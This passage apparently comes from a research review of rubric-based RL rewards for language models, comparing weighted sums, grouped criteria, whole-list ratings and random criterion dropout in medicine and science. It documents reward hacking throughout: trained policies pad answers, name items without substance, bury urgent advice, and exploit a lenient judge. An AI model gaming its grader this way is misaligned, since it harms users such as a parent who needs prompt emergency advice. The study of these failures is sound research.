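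Training the 4B model on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers also grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. For the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of these criteria concerns verbose or indirect referrals, which could distract the parent from seeking care. Answer D in the fever example has the same fault.

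### How grouping changes the incentive

In ProRubric, the paper's grouping method introduced earlier, each group covers one phase of the task. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i, which for a prohibition means avoiding the fault, and 0 otherwise. Then

verdict on group k: Sₖ = Π qᵢ over the criteria in the group

weight of group k: Wₖ = Σ |wᵢ| over the criteria in the group

reward = Σ WₖSₖ / Σ Wₖ

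If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability pᵢ, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

∂E[reward]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ W) × Π pⱼ over the other criteria in the group

Under a weighted sum of positive criteria, improving criterion i raises the reward at the rate wᵢ/Σw, however well the policy does on the others. Suppose a group has eight criteria of equal weight. If they are multiplied instead, improving one raises the reward more than under the sum only when the product of the other seven probabilities exceeds 1/8, or about 74% each if they are equal. If the policy meets each of the others half the time, the improvement adds one-sixteenth as much as under the sum. If it always meets the others, so that only this criterion is missing, the improvement adds eight times as much.

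In training, the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns one verdict, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. For ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro first rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends in its failure clause. In a control version, called verbatim grouping, the judge receives a list of the original criteria and an instruction that all of them must hold.

A second control asks the judge for a single rating from 1 to 10 for the whole list.

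### What the controls show

The table gives results for the 4B model, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim grouping | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole-list rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
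| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Verbatim grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. It beat the weighted sum on every seed, by 3.5 to 14.5 points. The 8B model also did worst under the weighted sum, scoring 29.5, compared with 40.9 for verbatim grouping, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for the whole-list rating. Partial credit, where the judge grades each group from 0 to 3, did about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts, so strict grading of the groups doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

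Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. This rules out length as the main cause within this range, though the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

The KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it prevented most of the learning. At β = 0.04, coverage ended less than two points above the untrained model's. ProRubric reached a better compromise at β = 0.01, with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5. Before these runs, the team predicted that ProRubric would lead the weighted sum in appropriateness by at least 10 points at β = 0.005 and at least 5 at β = 0.04. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so the second prediction failed.

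The team tested a fairly mild change in weights. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria that ask for needless tests a weight of −1. If the original weights were equal, four ordinary criteria would still outweigh one critical criterion, so the result doesn't show what larger differences in weight would do.

In another control, the team trained the model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, each the best of six by rubric score, without reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about as high as ProRubric's, so high coverage doesn't require a loss of appropriateness. But the model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions.

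### A test to run before training

The paper also measures what each reward encourages before any training takes place. A designer can copy the procedure:

1. Choose a few hundred training prompts and have the untrained model answer them. The team used 300 clinical cases.
2. Make several copies of each answer, each with one edit that a policy might learn. Useful edits include naming a relevant item without discussing it, adding a needless test, and deleting the most important advice.
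3. Make one more copy that paraphrases the answer without changing its meaning.
4. Score the originals and the copies with the training judge, under each reward being considered.
5. Average the change in reward for each edit, and compare it with the change for the paraphrase, which shows how much the judge reacts to wording alone.

The table gives the paper's results on a scale where the maximum reward is 100.

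| Edit | Weighted sum | Verbatim grouping | Whole-list rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy part of a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

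Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops its key advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points, if the two effects are additive. The other rewards remove most of the gain from naming an extra item, but none of them penalizes dropping the key advice much. They therefore seem to help mainly by discouraging padding. With grouping, the penalty may be small because many answers already fail the group that contains the advice, so dropping it doesn't lower their score further.

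The test measures incentives only near the untrained model's answers, and only for edits that someone thought to try. It also didn't fully predict which subjects would get worse. The next table compares how much the weighted sum rewards two edits with the change in appropriateness after training. To compare subjects, the team scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material.

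| Subject | Name an item | Add unrequested substance | Change under weighted sum | Change under ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, naming an item earned no reward, yet appropriateness fell further than in dialogue. The paper attributes this to the science reward still encouraging accurate material nobody had asked for. But the writing reward encouraged such material even more, and the paper does not explain why writing improved.

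### How much of the loss the weighted sum explains

The evidence against the weighted sum is strongest in medicine and dialogue. In science, verbatim grouping recovered 2.6 points and the whole-list rating recovered between 0.5 and 3.2, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so most of ProRubric's gain in science depends on rewriting the criteria as well as grouping them. The science rubrics also had only 7.5 criteria per question and included negative weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form.

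Even in medicine, every version trained by reinforcement learning ended below the untrained model. The paper attributes the remaining gap to compensation between groups, since ProRubric still adds up its groups. Its own controls count against this explanation, because the single-group version and the whole-list rating have nothing to add up and still ended about 17 points below the untrained model, roughly 60% of the original loss. The single-group version is an imperfect test, because in about two-thirds of its sampled groups of responses, every response received the same reward, but its answers still tripled in length.

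Judge errors may account for some of the remaining gap. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both graded the untrained model's answers. On 27.5% of the physician criteria, Doubao-lite gave a pass and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a fail. After training on the weighted sum, this share rose to between 44% and 46%. The policy had moved towards answers that the training judge's family rates too generously, at least by DeepSeek-V4-Pro's standards.

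The choice of final judge also affects the size of the result. Appropriateness scores from three judges were as follows.

| Reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Doubao-lite | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 78.0 | 33.7 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 69.8 | 14.4 |
| Verbatim grouping | 34.9 | 73.9 | 22.4 |
| Whole-list rating | 36.7 | 77.8 | 21.6 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 75.9 | 20.3 |

All three judges ranked the untrained model first and the weighted sum last. The whole-list rating recovers nearly all of the loss by Doubao-lite's scores, but less than 40% by the other two judges' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a macro F1 of 0.62 against physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. No physicians compared the trained models' answers. When judges saw no rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model over ProRubric's in 80% of decided medical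 pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33%.

Besides the formula, the controls also change how the judge evaluates answers. With verbatim grouping, the judge considers several criteria together, which may make it stricter or more attentive. When it rates an answer against the whole list, it can apply unwritten requirements. The edit test suggests that it did, because the rating fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended an unnecessary test, even though no criterion forbade it. A cleaner experiment would collect a separate verdict on each criterion and multiply the verdicts in code.

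*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* comes closer to that experiment, because its rewards combine the same kind of separate verdicts in different ways. Its prerequisite graph did better than a plain sum, but strict gates did worse. The rule for combining verdicts can therefore change the result of training by itself, but stricter rules aren't always better. This is compatible with the finding in *From Structure to Validity* that aggregation hardly matters when judges score a fixed set of responses, because training can move a policy towards responses to which the rules give different scores.

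### What only a new criterion can repair

In the fever example, changing how the criteria are combined can fix the problem with answer B, which lacks the emergency advice, but only a new requirement can fix the problem with answer D, which buries that advice. The table includes answer E, which opens with the emergency advice and covers the rest briefly. The grouped versions put C1 in one group and the three home-care criteria in another.

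| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights, gate on C1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two groups | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two groups, both with the clause "delays urgent care" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |

Giving C1 priority through a gate removes B's reward. Grouping alone doesn't, because B completes the home-care group. The failure clause removes the reward of both B and D and leaves E as the only maximiser, but it does so by adding a timing requirement. ProRubric therefore changes the criteria as well as how they are combined. When the team deleted the failure clauses, appropriateness fell from 36.8 to 34.5. The deletion removed only sentences with explicit failure phrases, so the clauses' full contribution could be larger.

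The paper's examples of bad answers look more like D than B. One advises calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters. This favours the explanation that the rubrics lack criteria, and another experiment in the appendix supports it more directly. The team added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
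|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Whole-list rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding one criterion while keeping the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as verbatim grouping did. The two repairs also worked well together. These results suggest that both explanations are partly right and that neither repair makes the other unnecessary.

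The new criterion had some advantages, however, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria that measure success and carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The training judge also applied it poorly. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's failures on this criterion, it rated 52% of them unwarranted. Adding rubric terms to an answer made it much more likely to fail, while deleting the key sentence hardly affected the verdict, so the criterion mostly discouraged padding.

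Mahmoud and colleagues call their own evidence correlational, and they propose tests like the added criterion as a next step. This test uses rubrics from the same collection as theirs. A more informative version would use several specific prohibitions and have physicians compare the answers.

### A difference in what training reaches

If some answer can meet every criterion, the weighted sum and verbatim grouping have the same maximisers, by the proof given earlier, so the difference between 26.0 and 34.9 can't come from different best answers. The main runs had no KL penalty, so the difference can't come from different KL-regularised optima either. The experiment shows a difference in the policy that training reached after 300 steps.

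This reasoning assumes that the judge applies each criterion the same way whether it is separate or grouped, and that the criteria don't conflict. ProRubric warns its rewriting model that some criteria may be "redundant, mutually exclusive, or simply wrong". If two criteria in a group contradict each other, no answer can earn that group's weight under verbatim grouping, and the maximisers may differ.

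To see whether longer training changes the gap, the team retrained some models and tested them every 50 steps. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. The lead shrank from 14.4 points to 11.5, so ProRubric may partly delay the decline rather than prevent it. Comparing only the best possible answers under each method would not reveal these differences.

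### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout keeps the weighted sum but changes which criteria count at each training step. Yang and colleagues randomly remove a fraction f of a rubric's criteria, keep at least three, and score all responses to the prompt on the same remaining criteria. When a criterion is removed, a policy that has learned a shortcut for satisfying it gets no reward for using that shortcut.

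Let δₖ be a response's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict on it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and if each criterion drops out independently, the response's advantage has

average = (1 − f) × Σ wₖδₖ

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

On average, dropout only shrinks the advantage, so it doesn't change which responses training favours. It also adds noise, which is greatest when a response's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. If the δ values are the same, an advantage from one criterion of weight 4 has four times the variance of an equal advantage from four criteria of weight 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established mechanism.

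They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model. The table shows a stronger judge's scores on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

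The gains in medicine could be due to chance. The team trained the 4B medical model twice with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, about the same as the run without dropout. The larger gains in science are more convincing, though each comes from a single run.

Dropout mostly slows a decline that has already begun. The best score during training was similar with and without it, and the 8B science run without dropout peaked at 67.5, well above the later average of either dropout run. Stopping at that peak would have worked better than dropout, but it would have required the stronger judge to score checkpoints regularly. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria missed something important.

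Block dropout, which removes similar criteria together, beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical model, using the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout was 1.1 points worse.

Dropout can't correct the score of either bad answer in the fever example. With four criteria and at least three kept, B earns 1 when C1 is dropped and 2/3 when another criterion is dropped, so its average is still 0.75. D earns full marks whichever criteria are kept.

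### Comparing the repairs

The table shows each repair's gain over an ordinary weighted sum. The first four rows measure appropriateness, using physician criteria in medicine and the four general criteria in science. The last row uses rubric scores from a stronger judge, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

| Repair | Medicine | Science | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim grouping | +8.9 (4B), +11.4 (8B) | +2.6 (4B) | The judge also reads the criteria differently |
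| ProRubric | +10.8 (4B), +16.3 (8B) | +7.5 (4B) | It adds requirements as well as grouping |
| Whole-list rating | +10.7 (4B), +18.1 (8B) | +0.5 to +3.2 (4B) | The judge can apply unwritten criteria |
| One added criterion | +8.2 (4B) | Not tested | It resembles the criteria that measure success |
| 50% random dropping | +2.0 (8B) | +7.0 (8B) | Mostly single runs |

The whole-list rating has the broadest support and needs no rewriting. Gunjal and colleagues found that it did better overall than a weighted sum. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compared the two again. It trained a 31-billion-parameter medical model for 200 steps with each reward and scored it on two HealthBench tests, with and without a penalty for long answers.

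| Reward | Hard | Hard, length-adjusted | Professional | Professional, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Whole-list rating | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

The weighted sum scored higher than the whole-list rating on the ordinary scores but much lower after the adjustment. It produced answers about twice as long, which met 89.6% of the positive training criteria, compared with 72.9% under the whole-list rating. The team suggests that an overall rating stops rising once further items no longer change the judge's opinion, while a sum keeps rewarding each remaining item. It trained most of its configurations only once, but the gap on the adjusted Hard score is too large to dismiss easily as variation between runs.

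*Rubric Curriculum RL* objects that an overall verdict dilutes the signal from each criterion. In these medical experiments, the dilution may have been useful because it made padding less rewarding. It would hurt a designer who needs the policy to improve on one neglected criterion or needs to see why a response scored badly.

ProRubric is the better-supported choice when the rubric's criteria ask for substantive reasoning, as in science, or when the designer wants explicit verdicts. It requires a language model to rewrite every rubric once before training. Using a different model for the rewriting changed appropriateness by less than two points in the one run that tested this. At 4B, ProRubric averaged 1.3 points higher than the weighted sum across seven benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4.

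Some tasks suit a weighted sum. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings, the weighted sum scored 62.9 at 4B and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main methods and sometimes omitted less common ones that a complete survey would include.
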